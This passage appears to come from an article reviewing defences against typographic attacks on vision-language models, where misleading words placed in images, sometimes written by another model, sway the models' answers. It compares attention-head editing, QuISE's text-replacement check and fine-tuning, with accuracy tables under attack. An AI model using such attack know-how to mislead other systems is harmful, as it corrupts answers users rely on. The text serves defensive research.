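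Gating didn't clearly improve on permanent zeroing. In Gemma-3 the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.20), and in Qwen3-VL permanent zeroing was better.

### Why the edit does so little

The simplest explanation is that the word remains in the patch tokens. The selected heads are in the late layers, so earlier heads could already have spread information about the word across many patches, and zeroing a late head doesn't remove what a patch already contains. A linear probe trained to identify the word from the patch tokens before and after the edit could test this. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

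For InternVL3.5, they suggest that its adapter or its handling of visual tokens may be responsible. For example, an adapter that combines neighbouring patches could preserve a word even after the edit has weakened it in some of them. But they didn't swap or change any adapters, so this is conjecture.

They also say the lack of an effect is consistent with InternVL3.5's "higher baseline robustness". That fits the comparison with Gemma-3, but Qwen3-VL 8B is more robust than InternVL3.5 8B on every attacked split and still gains from the edit. *QuISE*, the 2026 defence that replaces text in the image, provides further evidence against this explanation. The table shows its results for four undefended LVLMs on SCAM's photographs and on attack text written by an LVLM.

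| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SCAM, printed | Text written by an LVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 89.2% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 86.8% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 67.6% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 99.0% | 54.8% |

InternVL3.5 is the weakest of the four on all three kinds of attack. It makes many errors that a defence could correct, so the edit must have missed their cause.

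A better explanation is that the method didn't find a stable set of reading heads in InternVL3.5. When Liu and colleagues trained the transcoders a second time, they selected almost the same heads as before in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL. In InternVL3.5's deepest selected layer, only a quarter of the heads selected in either run were selected in both. The gate did zero an average of 1.8 of the nine selected heads per image, but the answers hardly changed. Reading in this encoder may depend on many heads that each contribute a little.

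### Meaning matters more than appearance

The language model may also do much of the reading itself, by interpreting letters that the encoder merely passes on. *QuISE* is relevant because it compared edits to the appearance of attack text with edits to its meaning. It used 600 images, drawn equally from SCAM and two other collections. Averaged over Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, accuracy was 88.9% on clean images and 57.1% under attack.

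Five edits that changed the text's appearance, such as blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised accuracy to 64.6%, recovering about 24% of the loss. Five edits that changed or removed its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%, recovering about 93% of the loss. Three of these replaced the text with a more general word, meaningless letters or corrupted characters, and the other two removed it in different ways.

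The comparison is a little uneven because two of the edits to a word's meaning also removed its appearance, while the edits to appearance were mild (the rotation was only six degrees). The experiment shows that a word remains dangerous as long as the model can read it, but a stronger blur would presumably have protected the models too.

A second experiment inserted different replacement words in 1,810 images, varying whether the word was relevant to the question and whether it fitted the picture. A colour word, for example, is relevant to a question about the colour of a cloth even if it doesn't match the cloth. Among relevant words, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher when the word fitted the picture. Fit made little difference for irrelevant words, and accuracy was close to that on clean images.

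The encoder usually processes the picture without the question, so only the language model can relate the written word to what the user asked. The patch tokens must therefore give the language model enough information about the word. This helps explain why the heads Liu and colleagues selected make a poor target. In CLIP, those heads respond to scrambled letters almost as they do to real words, whereas an attack on an LVLM depends on which word is written. Wang and Ma's finding that vision-language models clearly distinguish the meaning of written words only in the final block also fits this explanation. Before that block, the tokens mainly distinguish words by spelling.

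The meaning of the added text also matters. GPT-4.1-mini answers 99% of questions correctly on SCAM, where the notes carry words unrelated to the object, but only 54.8% when an LVLM writes misleading text to fit the context. The two sets use different questions, but replacing the misleading text raised the model's accuracy to 76.7%, so the wording caused a large share of the errors.

### Letting the question decide

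*QuISE* uses these results in a defence that doesn't require access to the encoder. The LVLM first identifies text that could affect its answer. A program then makes two copies of the image and replaces this text in each with a different word unrelated to the question or the image. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, the system uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original image.

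The method raised overall accuracy under attack by 13 to 31 points in the four LVLMs. It works less well when a question requires reading, because the system may replace the text the user asked about. The two altered copies should then lead to different answers, which makes the system return to the original. Even so, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its performance on two sets of reading questions, compared with 40% when the system used one altered copy and no check for agreement. The method also needs several extra runs of the LVLM for each question, while an edited encoder adds no work once the heads are selected.

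*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes another approach, a vision encoder that receives a written instruction with the picture. Depending on the instruction, its output represents either the object or the text in the picture. An instruction to ignore text made the encoder more robust to typographic attacks. A different instruction can restore reading, which is not possible when reading is permanently muted.

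Waseda and colleagues instead fine-tuned LVLMs on attacked versions of the same scenes, paired with questions about either objects or text. A model that ignores all text does badly on the text questions, so training rewards using the question to decide what to read. They report that this improved robustness without suppressing reading. Liu and colleagues did not use the text questions in RIO-Bench, so the effect of their edit on reading in Gemma-3 and Qwen3-VL remains unmeasured.
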